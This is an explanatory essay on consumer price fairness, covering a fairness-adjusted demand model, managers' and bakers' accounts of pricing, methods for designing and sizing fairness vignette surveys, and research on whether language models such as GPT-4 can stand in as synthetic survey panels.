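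Y is the number of units sold and P is the price. ε is the price elasticity that customers would have if they did not care about fairness, and the model assumes it is greater than 1. The fairness factor F measures how much the fairness of the deal raises or lowers a customer's enjoyment of each unit. It equals 1 when the markup seems normal and falls when the markup seems high. If ε is 3 and F drops from 1 to 0.95, the seller loses about 10 percent of its sales at the same price.

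F depends on the markup that customers think the seller charges. This perceived markup is P divided by Cᵖ, the cost that they believe the seller pays. The full price elasticity, E, then becomes

E = ε + (ε−1) · φ · [1 − d ln Cᵖ / d ln P].

Here φ (phi) is the percentage by which F falls when the perceived markup rises by 1 percent, and d ln Cᵖ / d ln P is the percentage by which customers raise their estimate of the seller's cost when the price rises by 1 percent. If they raise it by half a percent, the bracket equals one half, the share of the price increase they attribute to a higher markup.

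Fully rational customers would not necessarily blame the seller. If they know that a shop always charges 1.5 times its cost, they can infer from a 10 percent price increase that its cost has also gone up 10 percent. The bracket is then zero, so E equals ε and fairness has no effect on demand.

Real customers, like those of the fan shop, underestimate how much the cost has risen. Eyster and colleagues compare this with other cases where people learn too little from what others do, such as auctions where bidders don't consider why everyone else bid less.

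Such cautious guesses hurt a seller whose costs have risen, but they help one whose costs have not changed, because customers still attribute part of its price increase to higher costs. If customers could see that its costs had not changed, they would blame the whole increase on the markup, and the bracket would equal one.

Two assumptions in the model have little support. The first is that F falls at least as fast when the markup rises as it recovers when the markup drops. This seems natural, but Eyster and colleagues say they found no evidence on it. The second is that demand declines smoothly as a price becomes less fair. In an earlier model by Julio Rotemberg, customers buy normally until they decide that the seller is too selfish, and then stop. Many of the catalog customers did stop buying. If most customers behave like that and have similar limits, a seller could raise its price several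 times with almost no loss of business and then lose a large part of it.

### How a short test can recommend the wrong price

Suppose, for illustration, that a product costs the seller $10 a unit. Let ε be 3 and φ be 1 at the price the seller chooses, and assume customers attribute half of any price rise to higher cost.

When the price rises by 1 percent, sales fall by 3 percent because some people won't pay more. Customers attribute half of the rise to higher costs, so they think the markup has risen by about half a percent. F then falls by half a percent, and since demand depends on F squared when ε is 3, sales fall by another 1 percent. The true elasticity is therefore 3 + 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.

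Now suppose the seller tests prices so briefly that customers do not yet notice the product has become more expensive. They compare each price with the alternatives in front of them, but not with what they used to pay, so the seller measures an elasticity of 3. In the model, customers judge the markup as soon as they see the price. The delay is added here, following Okun's idea that customers react more strongly later.

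The most profitable price is the unit cost multiplied by E/(E−1), where E is the elasticity of demand. With a unit cost of $10, the formula gives $15 for an elasticity of 3 and $13.33 for the true elasticity of 4. The table assumes that the seller starts by selling 1,000 units at $13.33 and that each elasticity stays constant as the price changes.

| Price | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
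|---|---|---|---|
| $13.33 | 1,000 | $3.33 | $3,333 |
| $15, as the short test predicts | 702 | $5.00 | $3,510 |
| $15, once customers judge the markup | 624 | $5.00 | $3,120 |

From the test, the seller expects about 5 percent more profit but ends up with about 6 percent less. In the full model the loss would be a little larger, because F becomes more sensitive as the perceived markup rises. With the straight-line version of F that Eyster and colleagues use, the loss is 7 percent.

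The result depends heavily on φ. If φ were 0.5, moving to $15 would cost the seller less than 1 percent of its profit. If φ were below about 0.44, $15 would be the more profitable of the two prices. A seller therefore needs a reasonably accurate estimate of φ to tell whether a breach would cost money, and a survey in which 82 percent call a price unfair does not provide one.

One indirect approach is to measure how much of a cost increase sellers pass on. In the model, a seller whose costs rise trims its markup to avoid seeming greedy, so its price rises by a smaller percentage than its cost. In the illustration, a 10 percent increase in cost would raise the price by about 9 percent. Eyster and colleagues collected four studies of manufacturers in Sweden, India, Mexico and the United States, in which the same cost increase raised prices by only about 4 percent on average. If fairness were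 the whole explanation, customers would have to care about it far more than the illustration assumes. But fixed contracts and foreign competitors whose costs have not risen could also hold a manufacturer's price down, so these studies can't isolate φ.

The loss may also be temporary. In the multi-period version of the model, customers keep updating their idea of the seller's cost until the markup seems normal again. If that happened here, F would return to 1, sales at $15 would climb from 624 to 702, and the price that looked better in the short test would be the more profitable one after all. Whether the seller comes out ahead depends on how long that takes. The catalog customers stayed away for 28 months, which would be expensive. The cottage cheese shoppers came back in six weeks, but only after the price had dropped.

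Even the ordinary elasticity, ε, is hard to measure. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, set 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 stores of a Midwestern grocery chain over 35 weeks. They compared the resulting elasticities with estimates from 34 other stores, where prices changed for the usual reasons. The ordinary sales records could not recover the experimental elasticities. So a seller needs to change prices deliberately to estimate ε, and to estimate E it has to keep those changes in place long enough for resentment to develop.

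### What sellers say they do

Since the early 1990s, economists in 14 countries have asked more than 12,000 companies why they do not change prices more often. Managers rated explanations taken from economic theory, and Eyster and colleagues compared the rankings across countries.

| Explanation for steady prices | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Implicit contracts: the firm has an unspoken understanding with customers | 1.9 |
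| Written contracts fix the price | 2.6 |
| Firms wait for competitors to move first, or fear losing customers if they raise prices alone | 3.6 |
| Certain prices, such as $9.99, have a special appeal | 7.5 |
| Changing prices is expensive | 9.1 |
| Information or decisions arrive too slowly | 10.2 |

Implicit contracts ranked first overall but only fourth in the US survey. The statement was typically worded as firms agreeing to keep prices stable, "perhaps out of fairness to customers". A manager who valued stable prices for some other reason could agree with this, so the ranking is weaker evidence about fairness than it looks.

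In the US survey, 64 percent of the 200 companies said that customers do not tolerate price increases after demand rises, and 71 percent said that customers do tolerate them after costs rise. The Canadian public had made the same distinction a few years earlier.

Eyster and colleagues also interviewed 31 bakers in Paris, Grenoble, Aix-en-Provence and Paimpol in 2007. French bakers can set their own prices, but these bakers said they raised the price of bread only when flour, utilities or wages became more expensive. They said they would not charge more on weekends, during the summer tourist season or while a local competitor was away on vacation, because customers would think it unfair and go elsewhere. The case of the absent competitor is almost the same as the drugstore question from 1986.

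Managers and bakers may say they left prices alone to be fair when in fact they hadn't reviewed them. Their behavior is better evidence, and electronic shelf labels provided a chance to observe it, because they let a supermarket change a price in seconds.

Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos studied a grocery chain that began installing these labels in October 2022. They searched more than 180 million observations from 114 stores in four states for brief, unexplained price increases, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels*. Before the labels arrived, such increases affected 0.005 percent of products on a given day, or one in 20,000. Brookings Register's *Shoppers wary of digital shelf labels* (2025) reports that the share rose by only 0.0006 percentage points afterward.

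The chain could now raise prices at busy times at almost no cost but did not, so the work of changing paper labels can't have been what stopped it. The study would not have detected a lasting increase made in response to strong demand. It also covers only one unnamed company, although the retail technology executive Asa Farquhar told Durbin and D'Innocenzio that changing prices within the day is "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise.

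### Other reasons to hold a price steady

A seller may keep its prices steady for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos argues that grocers set prices to bring shoppers back over many visits, not to earn as much as possible from one, and that they find it very hard to measure how customers respond to a price change. A store that can't tell whether it would gain by charging 50 cents more for ice cream on a hot Saturday has good reason to leave the price alone. Stores also compete for the whole basket, and a shopper may leave a store that seems expensive even if its prices seem fair.

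Fear of government can have the same effect. Hendel and colleagues cite a study of the 1979 oil crisis, when major US oil companies, especially the most prominent ones, held down the prices of home heating oil and diesel more than those of less visible fuels sold to power stations. In Britain, another study found that electricity generators charged lower markups than usual in the four weeks after the regulator publicly criticized prices, and higher ones in the four weeks before. Public opinion matters in both cases, but these sellers were worried about officials rather than losing customers.

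Several of these explanations don't easily account for why sellers treat rising costs and rising demand differently. If changing a price were expensive or customers' responses were hard to measure, sellers would hesitate to raise prices in both cases, but many say they hesitate only when demand has risen. Sellers who wait for competitors to raise prices could show the same pattern, since a rise in the price of flour affects every baker at once and each can expect the others to follow. But this can't easily explain why a baker keeps the old price when the only nearby competitor is on vacation. The baker may expect customers to remember an increase and switch when the competitor returns, which is the delayed loss that a short test misses.

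The bakers' answers are therefore the most specific evidence that sellers expect to lose from breaking the norm, but they come from 31 people describing their own conduct and don't show how large the loss would be.

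## Asking customers before the system acts

After years of selling bread, the French bakers believed they knew which price increases their customers would resent. A company whose software sets prices for thousands of products has to ask its customers, and it can't simply rely on another company's answers, because views of what is fair can differ by product. When YouGov (2024) asked adults in 17 markets about dynamic pricing, a third called it fair for live concerts and 42 percent called it fair for hotel stays.

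### Listing the price changes and writing the vignettes

The list of cases to ask customers about should be based on what the software can do, not on what the team intends. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) divides a pricing system into input data, rules, and the resulting prices, which can vary across time, customers and products. Inputs may include the weather, stock levels, competitors' prices and customers' past behavior. For each input, the team asks which prices would change if only that input changed. If nobody can tell, the team can feed the optimizer altered data and see which prices change. The list should also include prices that stay the same when costs fall, since some customers object to those too.

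Each item then becomes a vignette. For the fan shop, the basic version might read: "A shop normally sells a desk fan for $13. In a heat wave, more people want fans. The shop still pays its supplier $6 for each one. It raises the price to $16." Each variant changes one feature.

| Feature | What changes |
|---|---|
| Reason | The supplier now charges the shop $9 |
| Size | The new price is $14 |
| Reference price | The regular price is $16, and the shop ends a $3 discount |
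| Who gains | The shop gives the extra $3 to charity |
| Alternatives | Two shops nearby still sell the fan for $13 |
| Who decides | Pricing software raises the price, not the shop's manager |

The version where the supplier charges more also includes the heat wave. If it didn't, a difference in the answers could come from the weather instead of the cost.

The amount of the cost increase also needs to be stated. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, surveyed 7,612 Americans and Canadians about products whose prices rose fivefold when demand surged. Respondents chose between letting the price rise and having the government cap it. In half of the scenarios, supplying the additional units also cost the company more, which raised acceptance of the increase by only 4.7 percentage points. The Canadian grocer's 30-cent increase exactly matched his extra cost, whereas a general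 mention of higher costs may do little to excuse a fivefold increase.

A result can also depend on something peculiar to fans, so the team should test the same contrast on several products. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten well-chosen cases are often enough if researchers look at each result as well as the average. He reanalyzed a study with 20 pairs of vignettes about revealing someone's secret misdeed. On average, people found it more acceptable to reveal an intentional act, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself on purpose, and respondents may have wanted to get him help. If people object to paying more during a heat wave for bottled water but not for ice cream, they may be reacting to need rather than to higher demand.

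Each person should see only one version of a contrast, as in the 1986 surveys, but can judge separate scenarios about a fan, a hotel room and a delivery fee. Alternatively, the team can show the same person both versions a long time apart. Elias and colleagues waited seven months before showing some respondents the second version.

Respondents answer on the same four-point scale, which has no middle option, so they must take a side. The team should record the share who answer "very unfair" as well as the total share who call the act unfair, because people who answer "very unfair" are probably the most likely to complain.

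### When software sets the price

Recent studies disagree about whether people judge a price more harshly when an algorithm sets it. Columbia Business School describes four experiments by Nofar Duani, Alixandra Barasch and Vicki Morwitz, with 276 to 469 online participants each. When a price depended on personal characteristics such as age or gender, people thought it was fairer and felt less judged if an algorithm rather than a human manager had set it. UNSW BusinessThink's *What really happens when tourists turn to algorithms for fair pricing?* reports a similar result for hospitality, even among people who had only read a news article about the company's pricing.

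That advantage may not extend to surge pricing. According to Columbia Business School, the preference for algorithms shrank when prices depended on time. Barasch goes further in Analysis Group's *Understanding Consumer Behavior in the Digital Age*. She says people are more uncomfortable with an algorithm than with a human when prices vary with the time of day or demand, and suggests this is because people associate algorithms with constant monitoring and a greater ability to take advantage of customers.

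Mamen and Hem (2025), in *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms*, asked 600 fans of English Premier League football about dynamic pricing. The fans rated algorithms designed by people as fairer than AI-driven ones, which they found less transparent. But Kaplan (2025), in *Who Prices the Beef?*, found in a field study and three experiments that AI-driven pricing made people more willing to buy, though they were less forgiving when an AI overcharged them by mistake than when a human did.

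Some of these studies compare an algorithm with a manager, while Mamen and Hem compare one kind of algorithm with another, and Kaplan measured willingness to buy rather than fairness. Even a clear preference for algorithms would not mean that people think the price itself is fair. A team that plans to let software post prices should therefore include the last row of the table in its own survey.

### How many people to ask

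If a share p of n randomly chosen people call an act unfair, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the snow shovel question, the sample proportion was 0.82 and the sample size was 107, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The true figure was probably between 75 and 89 percent.

Comparing two versions takes many more people. If p₁ and p₂ are the true shares and p̄ is their average, each version needs

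n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 0.84 gives the survey 80 percent power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

| True shares | People per version |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | About 1,470 |

Testing the basic fan vignette and its six variants separately would take 2,492 people, with 356 for each version. A design that chooses each feature at random for each respondent, as Elias and colleagues did, needs fewer people. Each feature then splits the same sample in half, so 700 to 800 people are enough to detect an average effect of ten points for any of the six. The team has to exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a shop that pays the extra $3 to its supplier and also gives it to charity. The average can also obscure an effect that appears only in some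 combinations.

These calculations don't correct for surveying the wrong people. A survey of a thousand online panel members may give a precise answer that is wrong for a discount store's customers.

### Predicting the answer for an untested change

No team can survey every price change, but a simple model can use existing survey answers to estimate how people would react to a new one. Suppose the hardware store had normally charged $20 for a snow shovel, had been selling it for $15, and ended the discount after the storm. The Canadian respondents weren't asked about this case. In the original version, 82 percent objected, which is odds of about 4.6 to 1. For the car dealer, presenting the increase as the end of a discount cut the share who objected from 71 to 42 percent, which multiplied the odds by about 0.3. Applying the same factor to the shovels gives odds of about 1.35 to 1, so the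 model predicts that 57 percent would object.

Working with odds keeps the predictions possible. The car dealer's wording lowered the share by 29 points, and subtracting 29 points from the 21 percent who objected to the more expensive lettuce would give a negative number. Logistic regression does the same calculation for all features at once. If s is the share who object, the model is

ln[s/(1 − s)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

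Each x is 1 if the vignette has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is that feature's estimated effect. For the discount, b is the logarithm of 0.3, or about −1.2.

The prediction for the shovels assumes that a discount matters as much after a storm as at a car dealer's. To test such assumptions, the team should leave out a whole type of case, such as every vignette about personalized prices, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the missing type. Leaving out vignettes at random is too easy a test, because a model fitted to vignettes about fans at $14 and $16 will do well on fans at $15. If the model misses by 4 points on familiar types but by 15 on those left out, the team should expect errors of about 15 points when the optimizer tries a new type of pricing.

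A 2016 Dutch survey shows why asking customers first matters. In *Does everyone have a price?*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) report how 1,202 people rated 15 pricing practices from 1 to 7. They calculate each practice's "net acceptability" as the percentage who answered 6 or 7 minus the percentage who answered 1 or 2. The table compares some of their results with the results we would expect from the Canadian rules.

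| Practice | Prediction from the 1986 rules | Net acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Airline raises fares when a plane is almost full | Object | −56% |
| Supermarket charges more where its rent is very high | Accept | −48% |
| Umbrellas cost more in the rain, with plenty in stock | Object | −47% |
| DVDs cost more in their first six months | Object | −2% |
| Supermarket gives loyalty-card holders a discount | Accept | +32% |

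The rules work for the airline, umbrella and loyalty card cases but do badly on the other two. Dutch respondents disliked the rent-based price about as much as the expensive umbrellas, even though it reflected a real cost. The question mentioned both higher and lower prices, which may have drawn attention to the difference between branches. Still, the result casts doubt on whether diners in Fresno would accept a restaurant's rent as a reason for a more expensive Big Mac.

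Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered several other explanations for the ratings, including transparency and whether customers had any alternative, and found exceptions to each. They did not fit a regression because 15 cases were too few. A team with 15 vignettes and six features would also have too few cases, however many people answer.

### Cases the team never imagined

A company can't learn from a survey how customers will react to a practice the survey leaves out. If Instacart had asked only about higher prices, it would have missed the objection to three different "original" prices for the same crackers. A company can spot such a gap when respondents explain their answers by citing something that no vignette varied, or when customers complain about a price change unlike any in the vignettes.

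Every survey should ask respondents to explain at least one answer in their own words. The team can also run the pricing optimizer on old data and write vignettes about a random sample of its price changes and some of the strangest ones. Cashiers and complaint handlers may suggest other cases that analysts would miss.

### Wording that supplies the reference price

The phrases "$3 more" and "no longer $3 off" give respondents different reference prices. In a survey of 1,233 Dutch people, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that more than 80 percent considered it unacceptable for online stores to charge people different prices for the same product. About 65 percent considered it unacceptable when the question described a discount based on online behavior.

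US polls on personalized pricing differ even more. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of voters think it unfair to set prices using personal data. When Talker Research, a commercial pollster, asked people to compare personalized prices with fixed ones, only 37 percent called personalized prices less fair. The polls asked different questions, but a manager could cite either result as the public's opinion.

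Companies can slant their questions too. Elias and colleagues raised acceptance of a price increase from 20.7 to 43.5 percent by describing its possible consequences. In one description, only 30 percent of people who want a treadmill get one in the first year, at $1,000, but new manufacturers then enter the market and 80 percent can buy one for $300. With a price cap, half get one each year. A seller should include such an argument in its questions only if the argument is true and its customers will hear it.

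To check whether the way a vignette is written affects the answers, two people can write the same vignette independently, and the team can test both versions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the team should report the range. The old price in the vignette should be the one customers recently paid, taken from sales records. Because customers tend to underestimate how much a seller's costs have risen, the team should also test a version that leaves the cost out, as a price tag does.

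### Practices that people condemn but still pay for

Most Dutch respondents disliked airlines' raising fares as planes filled up, but people keep buying tickets.

Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, measured the gap between what people say they will do and what they do, though not for prices. They asked Hungarians whether they would give researchers their social media data, and nine months later invited the same people to do so. Of the 769 eligible people, 62 percent consented and 21 percent completed the process. The correlation between answers and actions was 0.28, so the answers accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in what people did. Attitudes predicted people's answers, while demographic characteristics were better at predicting their actions. However, downloading and uploading the files was a lot of work, and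 avoiding a shop may be easier.

Elias and colleagues found that people's actions matched their stated views more closely when the action was simple. They offered respondents an extra dollar if the researchers could also donate a dollar to a group that opposes price controls. People who had said they preferred price caps were 25 percent more likely to refuse. But this choice was another way of expressing an opinion, and refusing cost only a dollar.

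Shoppers may also fail to notice what a vignette states outright. In a laboratory experiment summarized by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notices about personalized pricing did little to help people recognize or understand it. A vignette describes the pricing as a news story would, so it probably predicts the reaction to a news story better than the reaction to a price tag.

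A practice can do badly in surveys yet have little effect on sales or complaints. It therefore helps if a company's survey also asks about a practice its customers already live with. If 60 percent condemn an existing weekend surcharge that has caused no trouble, the same result for a new plan is less alarming, though customers have had time to get used to the surcharge.

### A loud minority

An average can hide large differences between groups. In *Multiple Market Moralities*, Metz, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) argue that people hold several distinct moral views of pricing, which researchers miss when they treat everyone as alike. In the Dutch survey, older people, women, and people with less education or income were less accepting. A 60-year-old scored about 9 points lower than an otherwise similar 25-year-old on a scale from 15 to 105.

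People who complain may differ from most customers and still influence them. In a survey for *Grace Period is All You Need* (2024), respondents imagined choosing between two stores that sold the same hoodie at the same price. After reading social media posts suggesting that one store had failed to honor a promised discount, 47.9 percent said this would be a significant factor in their choice.

A high share of "very unfair" answers is a warning sign even if most respondents accept the plan. The team should ask whether respondents would complain publicly, and report results separately for its best customers and for people who rarely buy from it. Each group must be large enough for its results to be reliable. A well-known company should also survey the general public, since people did not have to be regular customers to criticize Coca-Cola.

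### Answers that go out of date

A new law, a competitor's scandal, a year of rising prices or growing familiarity with a practice can change what people consider fair. Comparing polls that ask different questions won't reveal the change. University at Buffalo's *Loyalty Has a Price Tag* (2025) found that 52 percent of US shoppers disliked dynamic pricing. A few months later, six in ten Americans called it "gouging" in Ipsos' *People are not fans of dynamic pricing*. Opinion may have hardened, or respondents may have found "gouging" an easy word to agree with.

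The team can repeat a few vignettes every year with the same wording and the same method of choosing respondents. It should also repeat them soon after a public row over pricing, and again some months later to see whether any change in the answers lasted.

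## Predicting the reaction with language models

A company may have thousands of possible price changes to judge but only enough money to survey customers about a few. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can answer the same vignettes in minutes. A synthetic panel is a set of survey answers from a language model told to answer as various people. Some sellers may also let a language model set prices. Whether the model would act on its forecasts is a separate question, because it could correctly predict that customers will call a price unfair and still charge it.

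### GPT-4 and the snow shovels

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put the snow shovel question to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The store raised its price from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100. Before each question, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of six political personas, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". GPT-4 rated the price increase from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair). The researchers collected 2,400 answers, 100 for each combination of price and persona.

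The persona's politics affected the rating far more than the price did. Across the four prices, the average rating was 1.25 for the socialist persona, 2.69 for the moderate and 3.55 for the libertarian. Each extra dollar lowered the rating by 0.006 points, or about half a point from $16 to $100. Politics alone explained 80 percent of the variation in the ratings, and price alone 4 percent.

At $20, the price in the original question, the left-leaning personas always called the increase unfair or very unfair, as 82 percent of the Canadians had. But the moderate persona's average rating was closer to "acceptable" than to "unfair", and the conservative and libertarian personas rated the increase even more favorably. In a panel with equal numbers of all six personas, probably only a little over half would have objected. Horton and colleagues suggest that the Canadian sample, drawn from two large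 cities, may have leaned left. But nobody recorded the respondents' politics, and a researcher who can choose a panel's political mix afterward can match almost any survey result.

In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times. A hundred real conservatives would disagree more, so 2,400 simulated answers contain much less information than 2,400 human ones. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's answers, but not of public opinion.

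### Could GPT-4 have memorized the result?

The 1986 study is famous, and GPT-4 may have read both the study and many discussions of it in training. If it had simply memorized the answer for snow shovels, its answers would be useless for desk fans. Horton and colleagues ran three checks, each with another 2,400 or so answers:

- They translated the question into ten languages, including French, Greek, Japanese and Arabic.
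- They had GPT-4 write ten new versions with a different product, place or event. In one, a bakery raises the price of bread from $15 to $20 before a major holiday. In another, a shop charges more for sunscreen just before a heat wave.
- They had GPT-4 write ten "adversarial" versions, designed to make the same personas answer differently.

The table shows how far each persona's rating was from the moderate's. A negative number means that the persona thought the increases less fair.

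| | Original | Translated | Reworded | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | −1.44 | −0.60 | −1.01 | −1.17 |
| Leftist | −1.38 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Liberal | −0.73 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Conservative | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
| Libertarian | +0.86 | +0.85 | +1.22 | +1.21 |
| Effect of each extra $1 | −0.006 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.007 |

The reworded and adversarial versions gave nearly the same pattern as the original. Translation weakened it, and the liberal persona became slightly more tolerant than the conservative one. Horton and colleagues think this may be because the two labels mean different things outside English-speaking countries. A company that builds a panel for several countries should therefore describe what each persona believes rather than rely on a label.

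These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating an answer tied to the words "snow shovel". But no people answered the new versions, so the checks show only that GPT-4's answers are consistent, not that they are correct. In every example that Horton and colleagues describe, the seller also charges more because demand has risen, so a model that called every price increase unfair would do equally well. A harder test would include increases that people accept, such as the grocer who passes on the higher cost of lettuce.

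Memorization can also be useful. Horton and colleagues compare a game theory student who has memorized the answer to one famous problem with another who has memorized the definition behind it and can apply it to new problems. If GPT-4 learned the general rule about demand from the 1986 paper, it could apply the rule to fans. But the published rule can be wrong for some customers. Dutch shoppers, for example, objected to paying more where a supermarket's rent was high. A model that had learned its rules from the 1986 paper might wrongly predict that they would accept the higher price.

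In another experiment, Horton and colleagues asked four newer models to choose between two ways of dividing money with another person. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the people in the original study, even though that study was almost certainly in their training data. This is further evidence that models do not just repeat published results, but it is also a reason not to assume that they answer as people do.

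### Large increases and small ones

The Canadians' answers about the grocery chain did not differ significantly across price gaps of 5, 10 and 15 percent. GPT-4 rated larger increases as less fair, which seems to contradict this result.

The two results are not strictly comparable. The Canadian result concerns a lasting price difference between towns, while the GPT-4 result concerns a sudden increase after a storm. The Canadian figure is the share of people who called the price unfair, while the GPT-4 figure is an average rating, which can also fall when an answer changes from "unfair" to "very unfair". GPT-4 was also given a much wider range of prices, from $16 (7 percent above the old price) to $100 (567 percent above it).

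The conflict mostly disappears when the results are compared over the same price range. On a $15 shovel, the difference between a 5 percent and a 15 percent increase is $1.50, which at GPT-4's rate lowers the rating by 0.009 points. A survey of a few hundred people could not detect an effect that small. However, the rate comes from a straight line fitted to four widely spaced prices, so it could miss a sudden change between $16 and $20, the range that matters most to a shop.

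Other models may respond to size differently. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in a task where they could punish someone who had divided money unevenly. People punished more often as the division became more uneven. The models punished much more often when an even split of 15 and 15 became 16 and 14, but hardly more often after that, even at 20 and 10. The task did not involve prices, but the result suggests that a model may not distinguish a small breach that customers would only grumble about from a large one they would act on.

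GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the shovel question on a current model. A pricing team could run it in an afternoon. Horton and his two coauthors ran their experiments in minutes at trivial cost, and they publish the code. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company that makes the software, and Horton advises the AI company Anthropic.

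### The wrong people or the wrong answers

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, divide a synthetic panel's errors into two kinds. The panel may represent the wrong customers, or it may give the wrong answers for the right ones. In a simplified form of their equation, with a sum over groups of customers,

true share − panel's share = Σ (w − v) × t + Σ v × (t − m).

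Here w is a group's share of the company's customers, v is its share of the panel, t is the proportion of the group who would really object to a price, and m is the proportion who would object according to the model. The first sum is the error from a panel whose mix of groups differs from that of the customers, and the second is the error from the model's wrong answers.

Suppose half of the fan shop's customers are under 40, and that 40 percent of them and 80 percent of the older customers would object to a heat-wave price increase. Overall, 60 percent would object. Now suppose 80 percent of the synthetic panel is under 40, and the model predicts that only 30 percent of this group will object, though it is right about older customers. The panel would then put overall objections at 40 percent, which is 20 points too low. Having too many younger customers in the panel accounts for 12 of those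 points, and the model's error in predicting their answers accounts for the other 8.

If the team reweights the panel to match the shop's real customers, the forecast rises to 55 percent, which is still too low because reweighting can't correct the model's error about younger customers. The team can find that error only by asking some of those customers. Nobody can check GPT-4's answers about the shovels this way, because the politics of the people it was supposed to match are unknown.

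Tigre and Souto's rule is to trust the panel, correct it or not use it. A team may trust it only if, on the question at hand, the model's answers agree with human answers that the team did not use to build the panel. To correct it, the team needs human answers, a complete list of the people it invited to its survey, and a record of who responded. Every kind of customer must have had some chance of responding. Whether people responded may depend on things the team has recorded, such as age, but not on the answers they would have given. If these conditions fail, the team should not use the panel for that decision.

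The last condition is a problem for pricing surveys because customers angry about prices may be unusually keen to answer, or may have stopped opening the company's email. When Tigre and Souto simulated nonresponse that depended on the missing answers, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2 percent of the time. In a pricing survey with this kind of nonresponse, the corrected figure would look precise but nearly always be wrong.

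They also tested their diagnostics on existing data that pair people's answers with a model's. On the pricing questions, they found no failure for the sample as a whole. But the evidence did not meet their standard for trusting the model on particular groups of customers or on tasks that measured behavior.

New questions are harder to predict than familiar ones. In a study that Tigre and Souto cite, a synthetic panel came within about 4 percentage points of the human result on a question that pollsters ask often, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Pricing teams face the harder case because they mainly need forecasts for practices that nobody has polled.

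### Tests of synthetic panels in 2026

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026) reports a test of four models, two from Anthropic and two from Meta. The test used real answers from a long-running US survey of social attitudes and from a survey of values in 63 countries. Neither survey has questions about prices, but both collect opinions, as a fairness vignette does.

The models predicted the distribution of a whole population's answers fairly well. They did best when asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. A team that wants to know what share of people will object should therefore ask for probabilities instead of having the model play a thousand individual shoppers and counting their answers.

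Language models did badly at predicting individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On the US questions, the best model only tied with the table, at 59 percent correct, while a logistic regression reached 62 percent. On the international questions, every model did 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table.

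The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Americans' political views explain about 1.5 percent of the real variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the test, was wrong about which group held a view most strongly in half of the US cases and 72 percent of the international ones. Larger models were no better than smaller ones in this respect.

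This casts doubt on the political divide in GPT-4's answers about shovels. The experiment itself created some of that divide, because its personas differed only in their politics. But the models in the 2026 test also gave too much weight to politics when their input included a person's age, sex, race, education, region and party. A retailer that relied on GPT-4 might expect its conservative customers to accept a price increase after a storm, when many of them would object.

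Reversing the order of the options also changed about 10 percent of the two Anthropic models' predictions on the US questions, while repeating the same prompt changed 1 to 3 percent. A team should run each vignette with the options in both orders and discard any conclusion that depends on the order.

Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, gave nine models eleven tests based on 20 sources of human data. A model that did well on one kind of test did not necessarily do well on the others. Many were too consistent, as GPT-4 was about shovels. Giving a model more details about each person improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. Most of the researchers work at Artificial Societies, the organization the benchmark is named after.

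They also cite an earlier study in which models' predictions of experimental results correlated strongly with the real effects but overestimated their size. If the same holds for prices, a model may correctly predict that a surcharge will anger more people than a lost discount, but exaggerate the difference.

### Letting the model choose what to ask people

A synthetic panel is therefore better suited to ranking price changes than to estimating a percentage for each. It should not be used to rank groups of customers, because the models often chose the wrong group. A team can use it to decide which questions are worth the cost of a human survey.

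A pricing team can start by using the model to generate cases. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 write vignettes meant to reverse its own judgments, and the team can do the same. Given the fan shop's price increase, the model might produce a case where the shop raises the price only for online orders, or only after a rival has sold out. Some cases will be silly, but someone can remove them before the survey goes out.

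Next, the model ranks the cases by the predicted share of people who will object. Before relying on the ranking, the team should test the model on vignettes that its own customers have already judged. Unpublished answers are best, because they can't be in any model's training data. The team should also compare the model with a simpler method, such as a logistic regression fitted to earlier vignettes. If the regression ranks familiar cases equally well, the team doesn't need the model for them. The regression can't estimate the effect of a feature that none of the earlier vignettes contained, so a language model is most likely to be worth using on new types of pricing. The team should test it there by leaving out a whole type of case, as with the regression.

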